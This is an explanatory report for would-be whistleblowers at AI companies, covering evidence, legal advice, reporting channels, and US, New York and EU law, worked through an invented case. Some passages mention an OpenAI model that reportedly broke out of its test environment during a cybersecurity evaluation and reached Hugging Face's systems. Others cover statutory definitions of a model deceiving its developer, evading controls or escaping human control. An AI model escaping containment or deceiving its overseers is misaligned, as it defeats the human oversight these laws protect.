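# First steps for a potential AI whistleblower: evidence, legal advice and where to report

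## What an AI whistleblower does, and the choices that come first

A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and discloses it to someone who can act on it. In the AI industry, whistleblowers are typically engineers, researchers or contractors at companies that build AI models, and their concern is often a safety problem that nobody outside the company can see. They may disclose it to a manager, a board member, a regulator or a legislator, so whistleblowing does not have to be public or go outside the company.

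A person can be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense and have no legal protection. Protect, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, defines whistleblowing broadly in *What is whistleblowing?* as a worker raising a concern with someone in authority about "wrongdoing, risk or malpractice that affects others". A danger is enough under that definition, even if nobody has broken a law. Legal protection is narrower and, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for people with US security clearances, typically depends on the channel the person used and on a good-faith belief that someone broke a law or rule. Lawyers call a disclosure "protected" when it meets a statute's conditions, so that the employer may not lawfully punish the person for it. Such punishment, whether dismissal, demotion, threats or a lawsuit, is called retaliation.

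This report provides legal information, not legal advice. It describes the law and events as of December 2026, and different facts or a different jurisdiction can change the answer.

### An invented case

An evaluation engineer works in California for a privately held frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The engineer runs dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can help someone do things such as carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. A model fails a test if it can give that help, and the company's newest model has failed.

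In version A, the company publishes a safety report saying that the model passed. In version B, the report contains nothing false, but the engineer thinks the release is dangerous.

Lawyers have analyzed very similar situations. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold judged it highly uncertain whether even this company had broken any law. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, describes a case like version B in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Tests show that a model gives effective help with bioweapons, but the company releases it anyway, and no law forbids the release. California's general whistleblower statute would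 not have covered an employee who reported that.

Both pieces were written before California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law, so neither is a guide to the present law. The two versions still differ because the engineer can point to a false statement in version A, but only to a danger and their own judgement of how serious it is in version B.

### Dissent, leaks, theft and resignation

Internal dissent is disagreement with a decision. An engineer who argues in a planning meeting for another month of testing is dissenting, and nobody would normally call that whistleblowing. The line between the two is not sharp, though, and version B is close to it. "I think we should not release this" is an opinion about policy, while "The model failed this test, and the people deciding on the release may not know it" is a disclosure. An engineer who wants the concern treated as whistleblowing should be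 able to make the second kind of statement. A complaint about one's own treatment, such as a missed promotion, is a grievance, for which employers usually have a separate procedure.

Leaking is harder to separate from whistleblowing, because "leaking" describes how information gets out, while whistleblowing also depends on what the information shows. Veeneman, in *Leaking vs. Whistleblowing*, cites definitions from the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit law organisation. A leaker is an anonymous source who gives out unauthorised, often sensitive information about an organisation's inner workings, while a whistleblower releases information that shows serious wrongdoing or abuse of public trust. Someone who tips off a reporter about a model's launch date is only leaking, but one act can be both. Gold (2018), in *Leaking v. Whistleblowing*, points out that whistleblowers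 by their nature make unauthorised disclosures, and that the law sometimes protects them in doing so. She adds that people in power use the word "leaker" to make legitimate disclosures sound criminal, which frightens off others with something to report. A disclosure may therefore be legally protected even if the employer calls it a leak.

The clearest contrast with whistleblowing is theft of secrets, such as when an employee copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and takes them to a competitor. LawAI worries that an overly broad whistleblower law would protect such theft, letting a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring the right person. Honest whistleblowers can also get into trouble by taking far more than their concern requires. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Glossary*, from the whistleblower support group The Signals Network, advises, "Do not commit a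 crime to expose a crime."

Another option is to resign and criticise the company in public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company even on the basis of public facts. He put about $2 million in vested equity at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. Quitting and saying you have lost confidence in the leadership discloses nothing by itself. Kokotajlo's case became whistleblowing because his refusal revealed what OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign.

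### Four questions that decide protection

Whether the law protects a disclosure usually depends on who makes it, what it is about, what that person believes, and who receives it. Statutes set different requirements on these four points, and a disclosure generally has to meet all four under the same statute.

Some whistleblower laws cover only employees, not independent contractors or volunteers. The engineer in the invented case is an employee, which is the easier position. Someone running the same tests for an external evaluator, an independent organisation that the developer lets examine its models, might not be covered. Employees whose job is to find and report dangers in models face another problem, which Ganz and Koch (2026) call "duty speech" in *AI Whistleblowing Law*. The employer can argue that they were merely doing their job and made no whistleblower disclosure. US states do not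 treat this argument consistently.

Many statutes protect only reports of a breach of law. Others also protect reports of danger. LawAI gives the example of Illinois, where an employee may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Versions A and B differ here because a false public statement may itself break a law, while a dangerous but truthful release may break none.

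The usual standard for protection is reasonable belief, which Ganz and Koch explain as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. A whistleblower who turns out to be wrong can therefore still be protected. An engineer does not lose protection just because the test software later proves to have had a bug. But the engineer is compared with other evaluation engineers, who would probably have checked for the bug. People disagree about whether motive should also matter. The Council of Europe's definition, which the Handbook quotes, requires good faith. Ganz and Koch want the law to ignore motive, because employers often defeat valid claims by pointing to mixed motives. How the relevant statute treats motive therefore matters to an engineer who is worried about the model and also angry with a manager.

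A disclosure that is protected when sent to a regulator may not be protected when sent to a reporter. Bullock and Arnold note that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would protect reports of danger made to the appropriate officials or inside the company, but not those made to the media or watchdog groups.

### Anonymous, confidential and privileged

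People thinking about a disclosure often ask whether it will be "confidential" when they mean one of three different things.

When a report is anonymous, the recipient does not know who made it. In confidential reporting, as Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* describes it, reporters give their name on condition that nobody reveals it without their consent. Attorney-client privilege is a legal rule that protects what was said rather than the speaker's identity. It keeps confidential communications with one's own lawyer, made to get legal advice, out of legal proceedings.

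Confidentiality, anonymity and legal privilege are easy to confuse because all three sound like a promise of secrecy, but a conversation can have one without the others. AIWI offers confidential consultations on where to turn, and callers may stay anonymous, according to its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations. It also warns callers that the conversation is "not legally privileged", so its contents could come out in later legal proceedings, and asks them to leave out any details of their concern. A caller who heard only the word "confidential" might tell AIWI everything. Three organisations (LASST, Psst and The Signals Network) offer the combination people usually want, which is a free legal consultation that is privileged and can begin anonymously, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*.

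Anonymous whistleblowers are usually identified through the content of their reports. According to Protect's *Why staying anonymous isn't as safe as it seems*, the risk of exposure depends on who else knows the information, how large the organisation is and what identifying details the report contains. If only five people saw the failed test, good encryption does little to protect the engineer who reports it. Employers can also search for the source. AIWI's review of cases includes an account from February 2026 in which OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and documents, to work out which employees had access to leaked information. (AIWI drew on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them.) A whistleblower who sues over retaliation has to show that the disclosure was the reason for it, and Protect, writing about British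 law, notes that this is harder after an anonymous report because the employer can claim not to have known who made it.

A report becomes harder to keep confidential as more people learn of it, and sometimes the facts in it reveal who made it, even if the recipient promised confidentiality. A conversation with a lawyer can lose its legal privilege if someone the lawyer does not represent is listening.

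### The order of the first steps

Support organisations differ in emphasis, but together they recommend a fairly consistent order: a potential whistleblower should wait before disclosing anything, get advice, record what they saw, read their contracts, and only then choose whom to tell.

"No disclosure yet" includes disclosures inside the company. AIWI warns that escalating a concern internally may already expose a person to retaliation. Yet Gold puts the share of employees who raise concerns internally first at over 95%, and the people in all six of AIWI's named cases did the same. Reporting test results is an evaluation engineer's job, so it would be odd, and probably unwise, to hold back the failed result. The advice to wait applies instead to an email accusing the company of misleading the public.

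Taking advice does not commit anyone to making a disclosure, and support organisations never require one. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Lawyers* states that talking to a lawyer does not breach a non-disclosure agreement, the contract that forbids revealing confidential information. Someone unsure whether there is a problem can start with AIWI's Third Opinion service, which puts a question to independent experts without the person revealing anything confidential. The Handbook is slightly inconsistent about what comes first. *It All Starts With An “Incident” At Work…* puts a personal assessment of goals, money and tolerance for risk before finding a lawyer, while the Glossary advises seeing one as soon as possible. The order matters little, because making that assessment does not expose anyone.

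A whistleblower can start taking notes the same day. The Handbook recommends keeping a journal and dating each entry with both when it was written and when the events happened. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, advises writing it in one's own words and keeping confidential information out of AI tools. Putting such information into the employer's own chatbot would be especially risky. The Handbook also suggests photographing documents with a personal phone, but it is safer to follow its advice elsewhere to consult a lawyer, if at all possible, before taking company information.

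Reviewing contracts comes before choosing a recipient because contracts affect which recipients are safe to tell. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide from an AI policy group, explains that a non-disclosure agreement cannot stop someone from reporting unlawful activity to the government, but that this does not let them ignore the agreement in general. This exception helps the engineer more in version A than in version B, where there may be no unlawful activity to report.

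Disclosure comes last because it is the only step that closes off options. After seeing a lawyer, writing notes and reading a contract, the engineer can still decide to do nothing. Once the engineer has disclosed, nobody can make a manager forget who complained, or take a trade secret back from a reporter. *Strategy for public interest leaking* adds that once a whistleblower speaks out, managers can hide the evidence.

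The recommendation to get legal advice first is based more on practitioners' experience than on measured outcomes. Only three of the six whistleblowers AIWI names are known to have had legal support, and six cases are far too few to show whether it helped. The organisations giving the advice also provide the lawyers. Still, a disclosure can't be undone, which is a reason to get advice first even without statistics. The main objection is that preparing takes time, and a model may be released before the engineer has finished.

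### When the danger is imminent

The order assumes there is time to follow it. If people may be hurt within hours, it makes sense to tell whoever can prevent it, such as the emergency services or a colleague who can shut the system down, and to give them what they need to act. The whistleblower can call a lawyer at the same time or afterwards.

This exception is practical and moral, and the law may not contain a matching one. Ganz and Koch report that international best practice protects public disclosure when there is urgent or grave danger, but they call such protection "unprecedented in the US". That is a little too strong, since Gold describes a federal law that protects many civil servants who go to the press, but that law does not help an engineer at a private company.

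Most AI safety concerns will not be imminent in this sense. There is time for legal advice before a release planned for next month, however dangerous the model, but not while a model is attacking a hospital's network. If a release is planned for tomorrow, AIWI suggests contacting several support organisations at once, instead of the usual one, and telling each that the matter is urgent.

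## Which AI concerns United States law protects

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The letter appeared a few weeks after the public learned of OpenAI's restrictive exit contracts, as Bullock and Arnold recount. The signatories sought commitments from AI companies rather than a new statute. They asked the companies not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have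 failed.

### Illegality and danger

The signatories described the law accurately, and their description still holds for most AI workers in the United States. No general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railways, food processing and workplace safety (LawAI). State laws add some protection, but most cover only reports of legal violations, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They name New York as the exception, though Illinois also protects some reports of danger.

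Limiting protection to reports of illegality makes a court's job easier, because a judge can compare what the employee reported with a written rule, whereas a report of danger is partly a prediction. But the limit works badly for new technology, because the rules are often written years after the product appears. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts did not settle whether such services were legal until 2005.

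Sayidali and colleagues apply the same point to a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body, because the employee could have pointed to a danger but perhaps not to a violation.

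A new law can change which of the two kinds a report belongs to. If a state makes it illegal to publish a false safety report, an employee who reveals one is reporting a violation, and older whistleblower statutes may apply without being amended. California has already done this, which makes a large difference to version A of the invented case.

### California's general statute

California Labor Code section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry but not independent contractors. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The law protects disclosures to any government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an investigation or hearing, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.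 It does not protect disclosures to journalists.

The statute also settles the "duty speech" problem, because it applies whether or not making the disclosure is part of the employee's job. The company could not defeat the engineer's claim just by pointing out that evaluation engineers are paid to report failed tests. In a 2023 case about the nightclub Kolla's, the California Supreme Court decided that an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it. The statute may therefore protect an engineer who tells a manager that the safety report is false, even if the manager wrote the report.

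Section 1102.5 does not protect a report that only describes a danger. In version B, an engineer relying on the section needs to find a law that the release breaks.

### What SB 53 made illegal

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It gave AI companies new duties and separately protected certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The duties also matter to whistleblowers because any employee can report a breach of them under section 1102.5.

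The act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is nearly a year old and was based on what outsiders knew about training runs and revenue, so it is not a reliable way to tell whether a particular employer qualifies. A better clue is whether the company has published a "frontier AI framework", a document on managing catastrophic risk that the act requires of large frontier developers.

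Large developers must follow that framework. Developers must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The act's most important provision for version A prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The statute applies this rule to all frontier developers, although the Institute for Law & AI describes it as a rule for large ones. A second rule, for large frontier developers only, covers statements about whether they comply with their frameworks.

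An engineer who knows that a model failed a bioweapons test, and reads in the company's report that it passed, can now cite a specific law, SB 53. Bullock and Arnold doubted whether misrepresenting test results was illegal at all, but they wrote before SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that employees can now, for the first time, report such misleading statements to government authorities with legal protection.

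The engineer's case in version A could still fail, because the act exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The published result might describe a later version of the model or a test that the company repeated after adding safeguards, or whoever wrote the report might never have seen the failed run. The standard is reasonable cause to believe, so the engineer does not have to rule out every innocent explanation, but a belief formed without checking the model version would be easy to attack.

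Protection also depends on what the false statement is about. In a comment on an earlier draft of SB 53, LawAI described a company that lies about test results for a model that gives very effective help with conventional explosives. LawAI thought the draft would probably not protect a whistleblower who reported the lie. The enacted version has the same gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not ordinary bombs. The whistleblower would need to find another law that the lie might break, such as the federal ban on deceptive commercial practices.

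SB 53's duties can also help in version B, where there seems at first to be no violation. Suppose the company's framework requires a particular safeguard before it releases a model that fails this test, and the company releases the model without it. A large developer that does this has broken its framework, and therefore the law, even though every sentence in the safety report is true. Or suppose the report is accurate but leaves out the failed test. This may also be a violation, because a large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The act allows some redactions, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, so a missing result does not prove a breach. An engineer who sees a danger but no violation has reason to read the framework before concluding that no law was broken.

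If the report discloses the failure honestly and the framework permits the release, version B involves danger but no illegality, so the engineer needs the other part of SB 53.

### When SB 53 protects a report of danger

Only a "covered employee" can use this part of the act. The term means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include:

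- theft or alteration of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but it notes that the term could be read broadly or narrowly. A broad reading might include anyone in information security, since they guard the model weights, while a narrow one might include only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risk. A court may eventually have to choose between them. The engineer in the invented case seems to qualify under either reading, because dangerous-capability tests assess catastrophic risk.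 A product manager who sees the same result on a shared screen might not qualify.

The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that a catastrophic risk is the source of that danger. The act defines "catastrophic risk" at length. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

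- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

For version B, the answer therefore depends on which test the model failed. If the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, the engineer has a good argument, since one release of a pathogen could easily injure more than 50 people. If the model helped a human tester plan a cyberattack, the argument is much weaker. The Institute for Law & AI reads the act as excluding a cyberattack that a person directs, however large the damage. On that reading, a model that shuts down a power grid unsupervised could meet the definition, but one that helps criminals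 do it might not.

Even the bioweapons case may fall outside the act, which excludes information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from another source" (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). The company could argue that the model only repeated what is in textbooks. An engineer could reply better with a test that compared people using the model with people using a search engine than with only a transcript of alarming answers.

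A covered employee may take a report of danger to California's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the issue. Section 1102.5, by contrast, allows reports of illegality to any government agency. An engineer in version B who writes to a state senator or to the Office of Emergency Services may therefore lose protection that the same email to the Attorney General would have had. (Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns.)

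When neither California statute applies, the common law, which judges make through their decisions, may still offer some protection. LawAI says that courts typically forbid employers to fire someone for a reason that violates clearly established public policy, and that firing someone for whistleblowing often does. It adds that even a lawyer often cannot predict the outcome. The engineer should therefore not rely on this protection when deciding whether to disclose, though it may support a claim after a dismissal.

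### Whether SB 53 is too narrow

Critics of SB 53 object to the people and dangers it leaves out. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The most obvious omission is contractors, whom developers often hire to attack and test their models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act also does not protect external evaluators who make a report or take part in a government investigation.

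The threshold attracts even more criticism. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths appears not to qualify, and says it knows of no precedent for such a number in whistleblower law. The "single incident" requirement may exclude a model that threatens hundreds of people through separate events at different times. Employees also have to judge all this in advance, even though the technology's harms are new and their probability is hard to estimate. Someone who is unsure whether a danger would injure 30 people or 300 may keep quiet.

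A third complaint is about lawsuits. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that the act's qualifications will make them long and expensive, and criticises the act for not providing compensatory and punitive damages. The Institute for Law & AI says instead that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages, but it calls the state's penalty for retaliation meagre. The maximum is $10,000 per violation, for a company with revenue of at least half a billion dollars.

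There are also reasonable arguments for the limits. Employees who work on safety are best placed to judge a catastrophic risk, so restricting the provision to them should produce better-informed reports, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) counts as an advantage. LawAI worries that very broad protection could lead to the theft of trade secrets or spread details of a dangerous capability to people who want to reproduce it. A narrow bill may be easier to pass, and it would then protect more people than a broad bill that failed. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious AI safety bill, in 2024, and LawAI thought that SB 53's drafters had clearly aimed to minimise controversy.

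Worries about trade secrets justify controlling who receives a report, and SB 53 already does that by leaving out the press. It also keeps covered employees' reports out of the state's public-records system, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. But worries about trade secrets or careless reports don't explain why a danger to 40 people should count for less than a danger to 60. The reasonable-belief standard already screens out careless reports, so the casualty threshold mostly excludes careful reports of smaller dangers.

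### New York

New York Labor Law section 740 protects reports of danger without such a threshold. It covers current and former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors. They may report an activity that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. As in California, the protection applies whether or not reporting is part of the person's job.

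The statute protects reports to a supervisor or to a public body, such as a legislature, court, regulator or police force. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, so that the employer has a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The statute waives this step in several cases, including when the danger is imminent and serious, and when the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

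If a colleague of the engineer ran the same tests from the company's New York office, the colleague would have protection in version A and a strong claim in version B, regardless of the number of casualties or whether a human directed the cyberattack. The engineer in California generally cannot rely on New York's law, even if both saw the same failed test. Section 740 still requires a substantial and specific danger. A report that a model could plan an attack on a hospital network, supported by the test, is specific, while a complaint that AI is moving too fast is not.

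New York's own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early draft contained employee protections, but these do not appear to be in the enacted law, so New York employees would need to rely on section 740. A lawyer can confirm this. The RAISE Act can still help them indirectly, just as SB 53's duties help employees in California. Once the act is in force, section 740 will protect an employee who reports a developer for breaking it.

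### Securities law and listed companies

Two federal statutes may apply when a company's false statements mislead investors. Neither concerns AI or protects someone merely for reporting a danger.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who work for companies with publicly traded shares, for many of their subsidiaries, or for contractors that serve those companies. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has committed mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or has broken a federal law against defrauding shareholders or a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The employee can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator.

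The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers people who report violations of securities law to the SEC itself. The Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act's protection against retaliation does not cover someone who has reported only inside the company. The employer does not have to be publicly traded. Private companies also sell shares, and lying to the buyers can be securities fraud. According to LawAI, lawyers for OpenAI employees relied on securities law when they complained to the SEC about the company's non-disclosure agreements. The SEC can also pay for useful information, and by mid-2025 it had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion, according to Bullock and Arnold.

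The engineer's employer is privately held, so Sarbanes-Oxley probably does not apply. In version A, the engineer might be protected under Dodd-Frank after reporting to the SEC, but would need to reasonably believe that the false safety report deceived investors about something important to them. That is plausible if the company showed the report to investors during a funding round, but harder to argue if the report only appeared on a web page for researchers. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions that the SEC settled charges against two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI. Those cases are only a partial precedent because they involved marketing, not safety tests.

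Several major AI developers have been publicly traded for years, including Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Press reports from November 2026 refer to Anthropic's share price after its initial public offering, which would bring its staff under Sarbanes-Oxley as well. Anyone unsure whether their employer is publicly traded can search EDGAR, the SEC's free online database, for the annual and quarterly reports that listed companies must file.

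The main change for staff after a listing is that federal law protects their internal reports of securities fraud, even if they haven't gone to the SEC first. Listed companies also make many more formal statements to investors, including descriptions of the risks they face, so a false claim about safety is more likely to become a securities matter. A listing helps someone in version B much less, because shareholders have no fraud to complain of if the company tells the truth about a dangerous model.

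### The bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of the gap that the Right to Warn signatories described. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would protect someone who reasonably believes they are reporting a breach of federal law related to AI, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

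Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. Bullock and Arnold expect that the standard would probably not cover highly speculative fears about the future. Because the wording also covers the company's response, the engineer in version B would have to explain both why the model is dangerous and why the company's safeguards are not an appropriate answer. The case would be strong if the model failed a test and went on sale with no further safeguards, but closer to an ordinary disagreement if the engineer only considered the safeguards a little weak.

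The bill has broad support but has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block by objecting. The attempt failed, and The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

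In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Supporters of smaller measures often try to attach them to this bill because Congress passes it every year. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improved on the original by adding contractors, although the original already covers independent contractors, according to The Legal 500.

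The defence bill then stalled in the Senate for unrelated reasons. A vote to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed, and the House passed its own version eight days later, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still pushing to add other technology provisions to the final text. The whistleblower amendment had not become law by then, and its place in the final bill remained unsettled. If the protections do not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

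Other bills could remove protection as well as add it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would preempt, or override, state laws on the development of frontier models but leave room for state laws "of general applicability", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. They later split the draft into separate bills and put its safety rules into one called the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

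Sections 1102.5 and 740 apply to every industry, so they would probably survive. SB 53 is more exposed. If its ban on false safety statements disappeared, section 1102.5 would remain in force, but the engineer in version A would have one fewer violation to report. A federal ban on such statements could take its place, because section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law. SB 53's protection for reports of danger would be harder to replace, unless Congress passed a bill like Grassley's. The draft Great American AI Act contains whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's stronger.

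The override may be milder than the draft suggested. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that she might proceed without Obernolte. Until Congress passes a law, state law remains the engineer's main protection.

### Versions A and B under each law

The table assumes that the engineer reasonably believes what they report and reports it to a recipient the law recognises. The New York row applies to a colleague who does the same job there.

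| Law | Who can use it | Version A: false safety report | Version B: truthful report, dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Yes, because the false statement may break SB 53 or another law | Only if the release breaks a law, for example because a large developer ignored its own framework |
| SB 53's own whistleblower provision | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer | Yes, as a report that the company broke SB 53 | Probably, if the model gives expert-level bioweapons help; probably not, if it helps a person carry out a cyberattack |
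| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of publicly traded companies and their contractors | Not while the company is private; possibly after a listing, if the report misled shareholders | No, unless the company also misled shareholders |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report securities violations to the SEC | Possibly, if the report misled investors | No, unless the company also misled investors |
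| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not in force) | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Probably, because of the danger behind the false report | Probably, if the company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |

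## Which AI concerns European Union and British law protects

The European Union and Britain each have a single law that covers reports to a manager, to an authority and to the public, but whistleblowers have to justify more as the audience grows. They need little more than a reasonable belief to tell their employer, but if they tell a newspaper, they usually also have to explain why they didn't tell only their employer or an authority. American whistleblower statutes mostly protect only reports to the recipients they list.

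A mistaken report does more harm the further it spreads. A manager can check a claim about a failed test against the company's records and drop it if it is wrong, but the company cannot easily undo a false newspaper story.

### Who and what the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* sets minimum whistleblower protections that every member state must write into its own law. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people who work for a company's suppliers. This range matters to people who test AI models from outside a company, because California's SB 53 leaves out contractors and external evaluators. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report, and anyone at work who helps the whistleblower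 make it. Koivula and Koch point out in a 2025 guide for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, that only individuals count as helpers, so support organisations get no protection of their own.

The report must concern a breach of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection. Danger alone is not enough, but the directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach even if it doesn't break the rule's wording. The whistleblower may also report reasonable suspicions, attempts to conceal breaches, and breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

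Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the directive's scope. Their motives are irrelevant, according to the directive's preamble. Ganz and Koch want the same rule for the United States. Anyone who knowingly reports something false can face penalties.

### AI Act breaches since August 2026

The directive did not originally cover the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Article 87 of the Act adds it by providing that the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (quoted from *Article 87*, an online copy by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

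That sentence took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the European Commission said that protection against retaliation would not automatically extend to reports of AI Act breaches before then. AIWI disagreed, arguing that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the directive already covered it. The disagreement now matters mainly to people who reported before August.

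The Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, these providers must test their models, document the results, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". According to the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the large-scale risks that providers must address include cyberattacks, models escaping human control, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

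Many dangers are therefore possible breaches of EU law. California's SB 53 may not cover an employee who reports that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, because a human directs the attack, but in the EU the employee can report that the provider has not mitigated the risk of cyberattacks. The employee does not have to predict 50 deaths or injuries, although the risk must still be large.

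The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough, so an engineer who thinks the safeguards are inadequate may face a company that sincerely thinks they are adequate. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out steps for complying with the Act, which give the engineer a firmer standard for judging the safeguards. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta did not. A signatory that skips one of the Code's steps has not automatically broken the Act, but will find it harder to claim that it complied.

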